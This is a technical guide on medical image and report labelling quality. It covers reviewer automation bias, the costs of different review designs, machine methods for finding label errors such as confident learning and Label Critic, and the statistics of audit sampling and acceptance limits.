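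The measured rate of automation bias depended on which labels were used to score the students. They accepted a wrong suggestion in 15.6% of trials by the repository's labels and 7.8% by the panel's, with the doubtful images excluded. Extraverted students were less accurate by the repository's labels, but that association disappeared with the panel's, so a project should be cautious about choosing annotators by personality or attitude.

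### Why agreement after editing a shared draft overstates quality

Many projects measure quality by how well two people agree when they review the same suggestions. Sharing suggestions inflates this figure. Suppose a model labels 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Two reviewers independently correct 40 of the errors each and leave the right labels alone, so 60 errors remain in each reviewer's labels. Two people who label the cases from scratch and independently make 60 errors each are just as accurate. The reviewers will typically agree more often, though, because they leave many of the same model errors in place.

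| | Reviewing the same suggestions | Labelling from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per person | 60 | 60 |
| Cases on which they agree | 952 | about 887 |
| Errors that both make | 36 | about 4 |

The two pairs are equally accurate, but the reviewers agree on 95% of cases and the independent labellers on 89%. If the project sends only disagreements to an adjudicator, the adjudicator never sees 36 of the reviewers' errors, compared with about four of the independent labellers' errors. Two reviewers who accepted every suggestion would agree on every case and leave all 100 errors uncorrected.

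Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, found a similar pattern when 18 people marked events in surveillance-style videos. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, annotators who saw the same suggestions agreed with each other at 0.67, and those who worked without them at 0.62. Their agreement with the consensus of all annotators barely differed (0.64 and 0.63). The consensus included each annotator's own work, so this is a weak test of accuracy, but it gives no sign that the higher agreement came from better labels.

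The inflation is even greater when a project compares a draft with its corrected version. *DyABD* (Belton, Joppin and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of abdominal MRI scans from patients with hernias, with four muscles outlined. One person drew the outlines on about a tenth of the slices, and an expert corrected them. Kappa between the outlines before and after correction was 0.984, and the researchers conclude from this that the drafts needed only minor changes. When the expert later annotated six of the scans again, kappa with the original annotations was 0.899.

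The figures 0.984 and 0.899 measure different things, so the gap between them is not a measure of bias. The higher one compares each outline with an edited copy of itself, while the lower one compares separate annotation sessions and includes slices that a semi-automatic tool filled in. Also, a person drew the original drafts, not a model. But the higher figure shows only that the expert changed little, and changing nothing would have given a perfect 1. The repeat annotation is the better guide to how reproducible the outlines are, even though it covers only six scans.

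### What each review design costs and prevents

The following comparison uses an invented project with 10,000 labels, where checking a suggestion takes 30 seconds and labelling a case from scratch takes 60. A simple review of every suggestion takes 83 hours, and each design adds to that time.

| Design | Extra time | Error it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label first, then see the suggestion | About 96 hours | Accepting a suggestion without forming a judgement | Reviewers can still switch to a wrong answer |
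| Blind second reader for every label | 167 hours | Errors that reviewers accept because of the suggestion | Both readers may misunderstand the same definition |
| Blind second reader for 5% of labels | 8 hours | Undetected undercorrection | Corrects only the sampled labels |
| 200 planted wrong suggestions | Under 2 hours | Careless acceptance | Misleading if the planted errors are too obvious |
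| Equal effort to accept and correct | A few hours | Accepting because it is quicker | Hard to achieve for outlines |
| Tracking edits and time | Almost none | Gradual slide into accepting everything | The signs have other explanations |

The 96-hour figure for having the reviewer label each case before seeing the model's label assumes that the two labels differ in 15% of cases and that each difference takes another 30 seconds to resolve. A program can skip the cases where they match. This design gives up the time that pre-annotation was supposed to save, so it suits difficult findings and test sets better than bulk training data.

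The knee experiment used this order but did not compare it with showing the suggestion immediately. Its figures suggest that people often keep their first answer. Students changed their diagnosis in 243 of 2,550 trials, and their final answer still differed from the model's in about a third of trials. If nearly all the changes were towards the model's answer, students switched to it in roughly 22% of disagreements. The project should store both the first and final labels so that it can count how often a suggestion leads someone to replace a correct label with a wrong one.

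When the labels are outlines, a radiologist could click on every lesion before the draft appears. This takes seconds, whereas drawing every outline first would defeat the purpose of a draft. The clicks protect against the worst error, a lesion that the draft misses and nobody then looks for.

A **blind second reader** sees neither the suggestion nor the first reader's label. The REVEAL-CXR radiologists were not blind in this sense because they all saw the suggested labels. In the haemorrhage CT pilot, the grader did not know who had made each outline but still saw the outline itself. The physicians who recomputed MedCalc-Bench answers without seeing the existing ones came closer to the blind reading a project needs.

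Ideally, the blind reader should not have worked with the model before. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), students classified invented tissue images by the colour of most of their cells. A fictitious AI classified 50 of the 60 images correctly but got the other ten, all of one type, wrong. Students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of those ten, compared with 0.7 for students without it. In a second experiment, people who had worked with the AI kept making its errors after the researchers removed it. The task was artificial and the participants were not clinicians, but an annotator could easily learn to repeat a model's errors over several thousand cases.

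A project can estimate how often reviewers correct wrong suggestions by planting some and counting how many they fix. Beck and colleagues propose placing such items throughout a task, though they did not test the idea. If reviewers correct 35 of 50 planted errors, the estimated correction rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%. With 200 planted errors and the same rate, the interval narrows to about 63% to 76%.

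The planted errors have to resemble the labeller's real ones. A project that planted only wrong digits in the emissions task would have concluded that its reviewers caught 82% of errors, even though they caught only 31% of the errors that violated a definition. The safest source is mistakes the labeller has made on cases with expert labels. The project also needs a list of every planted item so that none ends up in the finished dataset.

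For a yes-or-no label, the interface can make agreeing and disagreeing equally easy by showing two buttons with neither selected in advance, so that either choice takes one click. A single button that accepts a whole set of labels makes agreeing easier than correcting. Where a correction takes longer than a click, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether suggestions are right and another group correct the rejected ones. The first group then saves no time by accepting a bad outline. The drawback is that a second person has to open each rejected case again.

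None of these experiments compares review designs on medical labels, so the choice has to depend on how much time each design takes and which error would do the most harm. For a training set, it is reasonable to combine equal effort, planted errors, tracking and a blind sample, which adds about 15 hours to the 83 in the invented project. For a test set, labelling every case blind is justified.

### Warning signs during the review

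The annotation software should record the original suggestion, the final label, the reviewer, the time taken and the type of edit. Gutiérrez and colleagues kept such a log and found that annotators left 24% of the suggested video segments unchanged, moved the boundaries of 65%, relabelled 50% and deleted none. Deleting none may have been reasonable for those videos, but the same pattern with a model that often draws false tumours would suggest that reviewers adjust the outlines without asking whether the tumours exist.

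An edit rate is easiest to interpret alongside a blind sample. Suppose 8% of a labeller's suggestions in the sample are wrong, but a reviewer changes only 2%. Even if every change is right, the reviewer leaves three quarters of the errors in place. Without a blind sample, a team can assign cases to reviewers at random and compare their edit rates. If one reviewer changes 9% of suggestions and another changes 2%, at least one of them is making many mistakes, though the team can't tell which from the rates alone.

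For segmentation, Chupetlovska, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, recommend tracking the Dice score and the time radiologists spend adjusting the model's outlines. If the same model's score rises while adjustment time falls, automation bias may be the cause. An unchanged model does not improve, so its outlines can match the final ones more closely only if the cases have become easier or the reviewers are changing less. Practice can also shorten adjustment time, but it should not by itself make the model's outlines more accurate. The comparison has to start again after each retraining, because a better model would produce the same pattern.

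Review time alone is a poor guide to whether someone judged a suggestion correctly. In the emissions task, people spent about 55 seconds on a table whether or not the suggestion was right and whether or not they judged it correctly. A minimum review time will catch someone who accepts a long report in two seconds, but not someone who reads it slowly and trusts the suggestion anyway. Tight deadlines are also risky. In the pathology experiment, when experts gave up a right answer, their estimates were further off under the countdown (28 points on average instead of 19), though the countdown did not make them give up right answers more often.

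When these signs appear, someone who has not seen the suggestions should relabel about 50 of the reviewer's recent cases. If the reviewer has been missing errors, the team needs to review that batch again before using it to train the labeller.

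## Finding label errors by machine

Some label errors remain after human review, either because reviewers missed them or because no one reviewed those labels. Before release, a project can run automatic checks over the whole dataset to find them. The fastest checks should come first, because they remove broken files and swapped labels that would otherwise distort the results of the slower ones.

### Rule checks

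A rule check compares a label with something that must be true, or nearly always is. These examples are invented:

| Rule | Violation | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Values lie in the possible range | A HEART score of 12, when the maximum is 10 | None |
| Labels fit together | "No finding" and "pneumothorax" both present | None |
| The mask covers the scan | 180 mask slices for a 200-slice scan | None |
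| The organ is on the expected side | A liver on the left | The patient's organs are mirrored, a rare condition |
| The volume is plausible | A spleen of 3 ml | The scan ends just inside the spleen |
| The organ is in one piece | A kidney mask in two parts | One part is a single stray voxel |

Krishnaswamy, Thiriveedhi and colleagues (2024), in *Rule-based outlier detection of AI-generated anatomy segmentations*, applied four such rules to 9.5 million masks that TotalSegmentator had drawn on more than 125,000 chest CT volumes. A mask passed if it had an empty slice above and below it, formed one connected piece, lay on the correct side of the body and measured at least 5 ml.

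TotalSegmentator rarely confused left and right. For 55 of 56 paired structures, more than 95% of masks were on the correct side. Results for the one-piece rule varied more, with more than 98% of heart chamber masks passing but only 13% of masks for the portal and splenic veins. Some failures are serious, while others come from a stray voxel next to a good outline, so this rule needs a tolerance. The volume rule needs a separate limit for each structure. The researchers based their 5 ml limit on the average size of an adrenal gland, so many healthy adrenal glands must fail.

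A mask can also pass every rule and still be wrong. In one scan, the mask for the twelfth rib covered part of a vertebra. Comparing the left and right sides of the body can catch some of these mistakes. For left and right volumes L and R, the relative difference (L − R) / (L + R) is 0 when they are equal and ±0.5 when one rib measures 12 ml and the other 4 ml. None of these rules checks whether an outline follows the edge of the organ.

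Small models can make similar checks on the images themselves. *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* describes two models that check whether an X-ray's tags for body part, viewing direction and rotation are correct.

### How confident learning works

Rules cannot tell whether a particular X-ray shows a pneumothorax. Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) present in *Confident Learning*, looks for labels that contradict a model trained on the rest of the dataset. It has five steps:

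1. Split the dataset into parts, often four. Train a model on three parts and have it predict the fourth, then rotate, so that every prediction is out-of-sample (made by a model that did not train on that case).
2. Set a threshold for each class. It is the average probability that the model gives the class among the cases labelled with it.
3. Find each case's likely true label, which is the class whose threshold the case reaches. If it reaches more than one, take the most probable. If it reaches none, leave the case out of the count.
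4. Count the cases in a table of given labels against likely labels, and scale each row to the number of cases with that given label. The cells where the two labels differ estimate the number of errors.
5. Rank the suspects by the probability of the given label minus that of the best alternative, lowest first.

Here is an invented example with ten X-rays, four labelled "present" for pneumothorax and six labelled "absent".

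| X-rays | Given label | Model's probability of "present" | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Present | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | Present |
| D | Present | 0.10 | Absent |
| E, F, G, H | Absent | 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 | Absent |
| I | Absent | 0.40 | Not counted |
| J | Absent | 0.80 | Present |

The threshold for "present" is the average over A to D, or 0.70. The threshold for "absent" is the average probability of "absent" over E to J, or 0.75. X-ray I reaches neither. The counts are:

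| | Likely present | Likely absent |
|---|---|---|
| Given present | 3 | 1 |
| Given absent | 1 | 4 |

The second row counts only five of the six "absent" labels, so scaling raises its one suspected error to 1.2. The estimated total is 2.2 errors in ten labels. D has a margin of 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80 and J has −0.60, so a reviewer would look at D first.

Separate thresholds help with rare findings, for which models tend to give low probabilities. If the predicted probability of a finding averages only 0.40 among positive cases that appear correctly labelled, a case labelled "absent" with a probability of 0.45 is suspicious, even though "absent" is still the more probable label.

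### When the checking model has learned the same error

Confident learning assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. Medical labels often violate this assumption because labellers miss faint findings more often than obvious ones.

Suppose a labeller misses eight of every ten small effusions. A checking model trained on these labels learns to predict a probability of about 0.2 that such an effusion is present, so the eight wrong labels agree with the model. If the threshold for "absent" is below 0.8, the method flags the two correct labels instead. Out-of-sample prediction does not help, because the same error is in every part of the dataset, and neither does adding more checking models that learn from these labels.

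Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, measured how many real label errors confident learning can miss. They had a human judgement on every label in RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents. In the test set, 11.8% of labels were wrong or doubtful. Using predictions from eleven models, confident learning found only 10 to 23% of these, and 40 to 57% of its flags were correct. It estimated an error rate of 2 to 6%.

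The most common mistake in that collection was a memo labelled as a letter. Letters had the most wrong labels, 31%, and the method found only about an eighth of them, probably in large part because the models had trained on thousands of memos with the same wrong label. The most accurate model found the smallest share of errors, so a better classifier isn't necessarily a better error detector.

### Looking inside the network

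A network can memorise a wrong label during training and then predict it with confidence. Two newer methods search such a network for traces of the true class.

Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) use the network's internal values just before its final decision in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*. Their method, ALED, fits a bell-shaped distribution to these values for each class, limiting the influence of outliers. It flags an image if its values are more than twice as likely under the other class as under its labelled class. To test ALED, they flipped 5% of the labels in four sets of medical images. The table shows results for one pretrained network.

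| Images | Errors found, confident learning | Flags that were right | Errors found, ALED | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 42% | 94% | 85% | 84% |
| Breast ultrasound | 0% | No flags | 7% | 29% |
| Retina | 14% | 26% | 47% | 32% |
| Blood cells | 29% | 100% | 91% | 96% |

ALED found far more errors, but the comparison may be unfair to confident learning. The paper describes training one network on the mislabelled images and does not mention the cross-validation that confident learning calls for. With a network trained from scratch, confident learning found 67% of the chest X-ray errors and 59% of the retina errors. The labels were also flipped at random, which creates the easiest kind of error to detect. Both methods nearly failed on the breast images, where the training set had only 546 cases.

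The second method uses gradients, as the heart ultrasound study did. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, observe that when a model memorises a wrong label, the gradient shrinks but its pattern across the network stays largely the same. Their label-swap audit ignores the gradient's size, finds the other class whose average pattern is most similar to the image's, and recalculates the image's pattern with that class as the label. It flags the image if the new label fits better.

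The audit was tested on ordinary photographs after a network had almost completely memorised their wrong labels. It found 31 to 72% of the errors, and 94 to 98% of its flags were right. It did worse on classes that people easily confuse. In one dataset, it found 28% of errors between closely related classes and 54% of the others. That is a drawback for medical data, where a nodule is more likely to be mislabelled as a mass than as a fracture.

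Clinicians have checked the top of such suspect lists in two medical projects. In *Reliable Mislabel Detection for Video Capsule Endoscopy Data* (2026), at least two of three clinicians rejected 78 of the 100 most suspect labels. *Data valuation for medical imaging using Shapley value* ranked chest X-rays by how much each one helped a model. Radiologists found wrong labels on 65 of the 100 lowest-ranked images, 20 of 100 random ones, and 22 of the 100 highest-ranked, so a high rank does not mean that a label is correct.

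These lists save reviewers time, but the figures don't show how many errors remain further down the lists. Benchmarks can also make detectors look better than they are. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark of skin photographs, counts a label as an error only if medical crowdworkers judged it "clearly wrong", so it leaves out disputed diagnoses.

### Comparing two masks with Label Critic

Masks need different methods, since an outline can be wrong in only one part. *Label Critic* (Bassi, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to choose between two candidate masks for the same organ. The second mask can come from any public segmentation model.

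1. A program flattens the CT scan into a frontal image that resembles an X-ray and overlays each mask in red.
2. It skips the pair if the two masks are similar.
3. The model, Qwen2-VL, answers whether the organ should be visible in this scan at all.
4. The model then chooses the better mask, using a short description of the organ's normal shape and position.
5. The program repeats the question with the images in reverse order. If the answer changes, the case goes to a person.

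Qwen2-VL needed no medical training for this. Among the labels it decided, it chose correctly for 97.5% of those from Johns Hopkins Hospital and 93.6% of those from AbdomenAtlas, or 96.5% over both. It decided 776 of the 1,450 AbdomenAtlas labels, so nearly half still needed a person to decide. The Johns Hopkins result is the better test, because the researchers had refined their prompts on AbdomenAtlas.

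Without a second mask for comparison, the model was 71.8% accurate on AbdomenAtlas, even with ten example labels in the prompt. Guessing would give 50%, and the model did no better than that for the gallbladder.

Label Critic also found 188 errors in masks that radiologists had drawn by hand at Johns Hopkins. In 133 of them, the aortic arch lay outside the region the annotator had worked on. That is an error only if the label definition includes the arch, which a project on the abdomen might not need. The other 55 were corrupted labels, for example with missing slices, and a rule check could probably have found many of them with almost no effort.

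The method finds large, visible mistakes. A flattened image hides holes inside a mask, and the similarity filter removes pairs that differ only slightly. The better of two masks can still be wrong.

### Predicting mask quality with SegAE

SegAE, which Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Large-Scale Label Quality Assessment for Medical Segmentation via a Vision-Language Judge*, needs only one mask. It takes a CT slice, the mask and the organ's name, and predicts the Dice score the mask would get against a good reference.

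Training the model that estimates mask quality requires masks that range from poor to good. To get these without having anyone draw bad masks, the researchers saved a segmentation network at ten points during its training and ran each version on the same scans. The masks improved from the early versions to the later ones, and comparing each mask with the reference gave its true Dice score. This produced about four million examples from 50 CT scans, covering 142 structures.

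On scans kept out of training, the correlation between predicted and true Dice was 0.902. On another dataset, where the researchers artificially shrank or enlarged the masks, the correlations were 0.850 and 0.775. Correlations this high are easier to reach when the masks range from terrible to excellent than in a finished dataset where most are good.

SegAE takes 0.06 seconds per mask, so it can score a very large dataset. It predicted a Dice below 0.8 for 12.6% of the masks in AbdomenAtlas and 8.0% in TotalSegmentator's dataset. Some of these low scores may reflect different conventions instead of errors. The reference masks came from a dataset that AI had annotated, with people screening the selected scans, so a mask that follows another rule about where the aorta ends could get a low score. A half-trained network also makes different mistakes from an annotator who leaves out the aortic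 arch in every scan.

SegAE is more convincing as a way to decide which scans to correct first. When the researchers used it to choose 20 scans for manual correction, the retrained network did as well as one trained with 30 randomly chosen scans.

### Near-identical vessels with different masks

*Decoupled Single-Mask Annotation Noise Detection via Cross-Sectional Patch Self-Consistency* (Zhu and Xu, July 2026) presents a method for finding label errors without training a checking model. Blood vessels look much the same in cross-section at many points and in many patients. If two cross-sections are almost identical but their masks differ, at least one mask is probably wrong.

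They cut about three million small patches at right angles to the coronary arteries in 1,000 CT scans, and searched for near-identical pairs. For each pair, they compared the disagreement d between the two masks with the mean μ and standard deviation σ for equally similar pairs:

r = (μ − d) / σ

If such pairs usually disagree by 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.05, a disagreement of 0.40 gives r = −6. A single pair doesn't show which mask is wrong, so each patch gets the median r over all its near-identical partners. A strongly negative median means the patch's mask differs from most of theirs.

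Patches with a median below −3 made up 0.44% of those from vessels aligned with the scanner's axes and 2.24% of those from the most slanted vessels, a share 5.1 times as large. Annotators usually outline vessels one slice at a time, and a slanted vessel appears in a slice as a long, blurred ellipse. Zhu and Xu call these percentages error rates, but they report no expert check of the flagged patches.

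The method misses an error if no similar patch exists, or if the match is rotated or has different brightness. It would also miss an error that most annotators make in the same way, because the median would then favour the wrong outline. Its advantage is that a reviewer can compare the suspect patch side by side with near-identical ones.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it needs | Errors it finds best | False alarms |
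|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checks | Written limits | Impossible values, broken files, wrong side | Few for impossible values, probably many for thin vessels in pieces |
| Confident learning | Several retrainings | Isolated wrong classes | 43–60% of flags on documents, 15% on photographs |
| ALED | One trained network | Isolated wrong classes | 4–71% of flags in the table above |
| Label-swap audit | One trained network and its gradients | Clear errors that the network memorised | 6% of flags on photographs |
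| Label Critic | A second mask and a vision-language model | Large errors in organ masks | 2.5–6.4% wrong choices, undecided cases excluded |
| SegAE | Good masks for its initial training | Shrunken, enlarged or missing masks | Not reported |
| Patch consistency | Many similar vessels | Local outline errors | Not reported |

None of these methods needs clean labels for the dataset it checks. Their false alarm figures are not directly comparable, partly because a larger share of flags is false when wrong labels are rarer, just as a labeller's positive predictive value falls when a finding is rare. The photographs had far more label errors than a well-made medical dataset should have, so the same methods would probably raise a larger share of false alarms on such a dataset.

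For a classification dataset, rule checks followed by confident learning are a reasonable start, because the software is public and the method works with any classifier. For organ masks, comparing each mask with another model's output is the best-tested option. An expert still has to read a sample of the images to catch findings that the labeller systematically misses.

### Why a person should decide

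A flag means that a label and a check disagree, and the check may be wrong. For example, in *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, experts judged 3,590 eye-screening images on which a model and the existing human label disagreed about diabetic eye disease.

| Existing label | Images | Label was wrong | Label was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 880 | 560 (63.6%) | 320 |
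| Negative | 2,710 | 140 (5.2%) | 2,570 |

Replacing every disputed label with the model's answer would have corrected 700 errors and introduced 2,890. Replacing only the disputed positive labels would have corrected 560 errors and introduced 320. Having an expert review all 880 of those labels would have produced a much larger gain.

Automatic replacement also makes a growing share of the remaining errors the checking model's own, because each new label agrees with that model. In a test set, this would raise the scores of that model and similar ones.

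Human review of machine-flagged labels helps only if it is done well. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) asked several annotators a short question about each flagged label in a set of street images, such as whether a marked object was a human. This corrected hundreds of pedestrian labels with less work than annotating from scratch. But the detectors missed up to 66% of the errors, and the researchers warn that low-quality answers can add more errors than they fix.

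Automatic replacement may still be justified when flags are very precise and too numerous to review. Flipping every flagged yes-or-no label reduces errors whenever more than half of the flags are right. At 95% precision, flipping 10,000 labels leaves 500 of them wrong. Reviewing all 10,000 would take about 167 hours at one minute each, and reviewers who decided 8% of cases wrongly would leave 800 errors.

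When there are more than two classes, a method can correctly flag a wrong label but suggest the wrong replacement. The label-swap audit proposed the true class for 39 to 93% of wrong labels, depending on the dataset, with a median of 73%. Removing the flagged cases from training avoids this problem. When Li and colleagues did so, test accuracy rose by an average of 11.5 percentage points, but their datasets had many errors and enough images that losing some did little harm. In a medical dataset, removal may discard the few correctly labelled examples of a rare disease.

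Automatic replacement is therefore best limited to training labels, and to one type of flag for one finding at a time. As the eye-screening results show, experts should check a random sample of those flags before labels are replaced, separately for positive and negative labels.

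## Estimating the error rate from an audited sample

Experts who check only flagged labels learn how often the flags are right but nothing about the unflagged labels, which may contain most of the dataset's remaining errors.

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) audited both rejected and accepted claims. One language model answered cardiology questions, and another checked each claim in the answers against the official guidelines. The checking model rejected 606 claims, and a manual audit found real errors in 284 of them (47%). An internist then reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the model's verdicts. From that review, the researchers estimate that about 452 of the 14,274 accepted claims (3.2%) were wrong. The range is wide (95 to 963), but the checking model probably missed more errors than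 it caught.

To estimate the error rate of the labels it accepted, a project needs a random sample of them. The 50 MedCalc-Bench cases that physicians reviewed are not a random sample, because the researchers targeted those cases for review.

### The steps of an audit

1. Define what counts as an error, and how serious each type is.
2. Draw a random sample of the accepted labels.
3. Have experts label the sampled cases again without seeing the existing labels.
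4. Have another expert settle every case where the new label differs from the existing one.
5. Calculate the error rate and its confidence interval.
6. Compare the result with a limit set before the audit.

The definition of an error has to state whether the unit is a label or a whole report, because the percentage of reports with at least one error can be far higher than the percentage of labels that are wrong, as with GPT-4o's labels for arm and hand X-rays. It should also separate dangerous errors from harmless ones. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a pipeline for training clinical language models, reports that a clinician audited 60 training items and found factual errors in six and unsafe recommendations in four. A labelling project could likewise count missed pneumothoraces separately from nodules labelled as masses, and set a stricter limit for the missed pneumothoraces.

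A language model is a poor substitute for the expert in step 3. Two models judged the same 60 items, and each flagged only three of the six factual errors.

In *Who labels best?*, Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) audited a rule-based program that had filled in 14 fields from each of 2,923 CT reports on pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung arteries). They drew 400 accepted entries at random and compared them with labels from radiologists who had not seen the program's output. One entry differed, and the CT report showed that the radiologist had made the mistake.

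However, the researchers sampled only from reports in which every field had passed the program's rules. This excluded the accepted entries in another 420 reports that had at least one failed field, although irregular reports seem a likely place for errors. The 400 sampled entries also cover 14 fields, or about 29 per field. If a field has no errors in 29 entries, its error rate could still be about 10%.

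Fink and colleagues took at most one entry per report, which matters because a badly written report can produce several wrong labels. Suppose an audit takes 15 labels from each of 20 reports, and the correlation between errors in the same report is 0.2. The 300 labels then carry as much information as 300 / (1 + 14 × 0.2), or about 79, independent labels.

### From a count of errors to an interval

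Suppose the experts find no errors in 300 independent labels. If the true error rate were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049), so the audit shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For n labels without an error, the upper bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For the 400 entries on pulmonary embolism, the bound is 0.75%.

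When there are errors, the Wilson interval works well even if they are few. With an observed error rate p, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If an audit finds six errors in 300 labels, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 4.3%, so the true rate could be more than twice the estimate.

The width of the confidence interval depends on the number of labels audited and hardly at all on the size of the dataset, so a rule such as "audit 10%" is a poor guide. In a batch of 200 labels, 10% is only 20, and even if the audit finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%. For a dataset of 100,000 labels, the same rule requires checking 10,000, which is more than most projects need.

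To plan the size of a sample, a team can choose an expected rate p and a margin of error d, then calculate n = z²p(1 − p)/d². *Large Language Models in Radiologic Numerical Tasks* justifies its 300 reports of each type with this formula, which gives 288 for an expected accuracy of 75% and a margin of five percentage points.

Sample sizes in recent medical work vary widely. In *ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians checked 100 of 1,500 questions about pregnancy records. In *ClinicalMC* (2026), three senior clinicians checked 4,000 of 7,079 hospital cases.

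| Audit | Sample | Share wrong | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MeditronFO*, factual errors | 60 | 10% | 5–20% |
| Xiang and colleagues, clearly wrong answers | 100 | 1% | 0.2–5.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o labels | 210 | 7.1% | 4.4–11.4% |
| Fink and colleagues, accepted entries | 400 | 0% | 0–0.75% |
| *ClinicalMC*, cases below standard | 4,000 | 6.7% | 6.0–7.5% |

(The intervals for Xiang, Zhang and *ClinicalMC* come from applying the Wilson formula to the published figures.)

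Even a large audit leaves the labels outside the sample uncorrected. The *ClinicalMC* team corrected the cases that failed. If it corrected only those in the sample, about 200 of the 3,079 unsampled cases would still fail.

### Why a random sample says little about rare findings

If a finding is present in 1% of cases, an audit of 300 random cases will include about three that have it. If the labeller misses half of all true cases, those misses affect only 0.5% of the dataset, and the audit has a 22% chance of finding none of them. Even if the sample contains three true cases and the labeller found all three, its miss rate could be as high as 63%.

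The problem persists for less rare findings. *CT Ventricular Volume Reference Percentile Curves Using Automated nnU-Net Segmentation* describes a manual review of 471 out of 9,622 head CT reports that a language model had labelled. The model marked a space-occupying lesion, such as a tumour, in 679 reports, so a random sample of 471 would include about 33 of those. If a sample held 33 true lesions and the model had missed three, the interval for its miss rate would run from 3% to 24%.

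### Stratified sampling and reweighting

Stratified sampling divides the labels into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. This lets a project audit a larger share of the labels where errors are likely. In this invented example, a project has 20,000 labels for pneumothorax, a second model has labelled the same reports, and experts audit 400 of the project's labels.

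| Stratum | Labels | Audited | Wrong | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled present | 400 | 100 | 8 | 32 |
| Labelled absent, second model disagrees | 600 | 100 | 15 | 90 |
| Labelled absent, second model agrees | 19,000 | 200 | 1 | 95 |
| Total | 20,000 | 400 | 24 | 217 |

The experts found 24 errors in 400 labels, but 6% is not the dataset's error rate, because the audit deliberately took more labels from the suspicious strata. To correct for this, multiply each stratum's error rate by its share of the dataset and add the results:

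0.02 × 8% + 0.03 × 15% + 0.95 × 0.5% = 1.1%

The same figures give an estimated sensitivity of roughly 67% for pneumothorax, since about 368 of the positive labels are right and about 185 true cases have a negative label. This estimate is very uncertain because 95 of those missed cases are extrapolated from a single error in the largest stratum. The interval for that stratum's error rate runs from 0.09% to 2.8%, and this uncertainty alone means sensitivity could be anywhere between about 37% and 77%.

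Stratifying only slightly reduced the standard error of the overall error rate, from 0.52 percentage points for a simple random sample of 400 to 0.49. But a simple random sample would include only about eight positive labels instead of 100, too few to estimate how often positive labels are wrong. If the main goal is to estimate how many cases the labeller misses, further audits should focus on the largest stratum.

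Masimov and colleagues used the same approach. They drew 300 accepted claims, and a second model disputed 11 of them. The internist checked all 11 and a random 89 of the other 289, and found three errors among the 11 and two among the 89. Simply pooling the results gives 5%, while reweighting gives

(289/300) × (2/89) + (11/300) × (3/11) = 3.2%

The paper says that pooling would overstate the rate about threefold, but by its own figures the factor is 1.6.

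### When auditors disagree or make mistakes

Auditors will disagree on some cases, and a majority vote or an adjudicator can settle most of them. The auditors should keep the rest as "indeterminate" and calculate the error rate both with and without them. In the audit by Xiang and colleagues, the three clinicians individually marked 95, 93 and 98 of the 100 answers as correct. By majority vote, 96 were correct, one was wrong and three were uncertain. The researchers conclude that fewer than 5% of the benchmark's answers are clearly wrong. If the uncertain answers count as errors, the rate is 4% and the interval extends to almost 10%. The clinicians saw the existing answers, which probably made them more likely to mark them correct.

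If auditors disagree with each other on 10% of cases, an estimated error rate of 2% is not very informative. The team should then clarify the label definition and audit a new sample.

Auditors also make mistakes, and these matter most when the labels are good. Let e be the true error rate, s the share of wrong labels that auditors recognise as wrong, and f the share of right labels that they mistakenly call wrong. The audit will on average report

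q = s·e + f(1 − e)

If 1% of labels are wrong (e), and reviewers flag 90% of the wrong labels (s) and 1% of the correct ones (f), the reported error rate (q) is 1.9%, almost double the true one. A team that knows s and f can correct the estimate using e = (q − f)/(s − f), but it rarely knows them well enough. In this example, if f could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, the corrected rate could be anything from 0.4% to 1.6%.

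A better remedy is to have another expert review every apparent error, as in step 4 above. In the audit of the embolism reports, about two of the 400 entries would have differed even if the program had made no mistakes, because the radiologists' labels were 99.5% accurate overall. Without a second review, the one difference found would have counted as the program's error.

That review removes false alarms but misses errors that the auditors share with the labeller, so an adjudicated audit is more likely to underestimate the error rate than to overestimate it.

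Auditors' mistakes distort estimates of sensitivity even more. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) simulated the evaluation of diagnostic models against imperfect labels. When a disease was rare, small losses of specificity in those labels made a model's sensitivity look much too low. The same can happen in an audit. If 100 of 10,000 cases have a finding, and auditors recognise all of them but also mark 1% of the others, they add 99 false positives. A labeller with a true sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98% would agree with about 97 of the auditors' 199 positives, for an apparent sensitivity of 49%.

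### Acceptance limits for batches

An acceptance limit is the highest error rate at which a project will release a set of labels. The team should set it before seeing the results and compare it with the upper end of the interval, because the estimate can easily be 2% when the true rate is 4%. The table shows how many labels the team must audit to establish, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below the limit.

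| Limit | No errors found | One error found | Two errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

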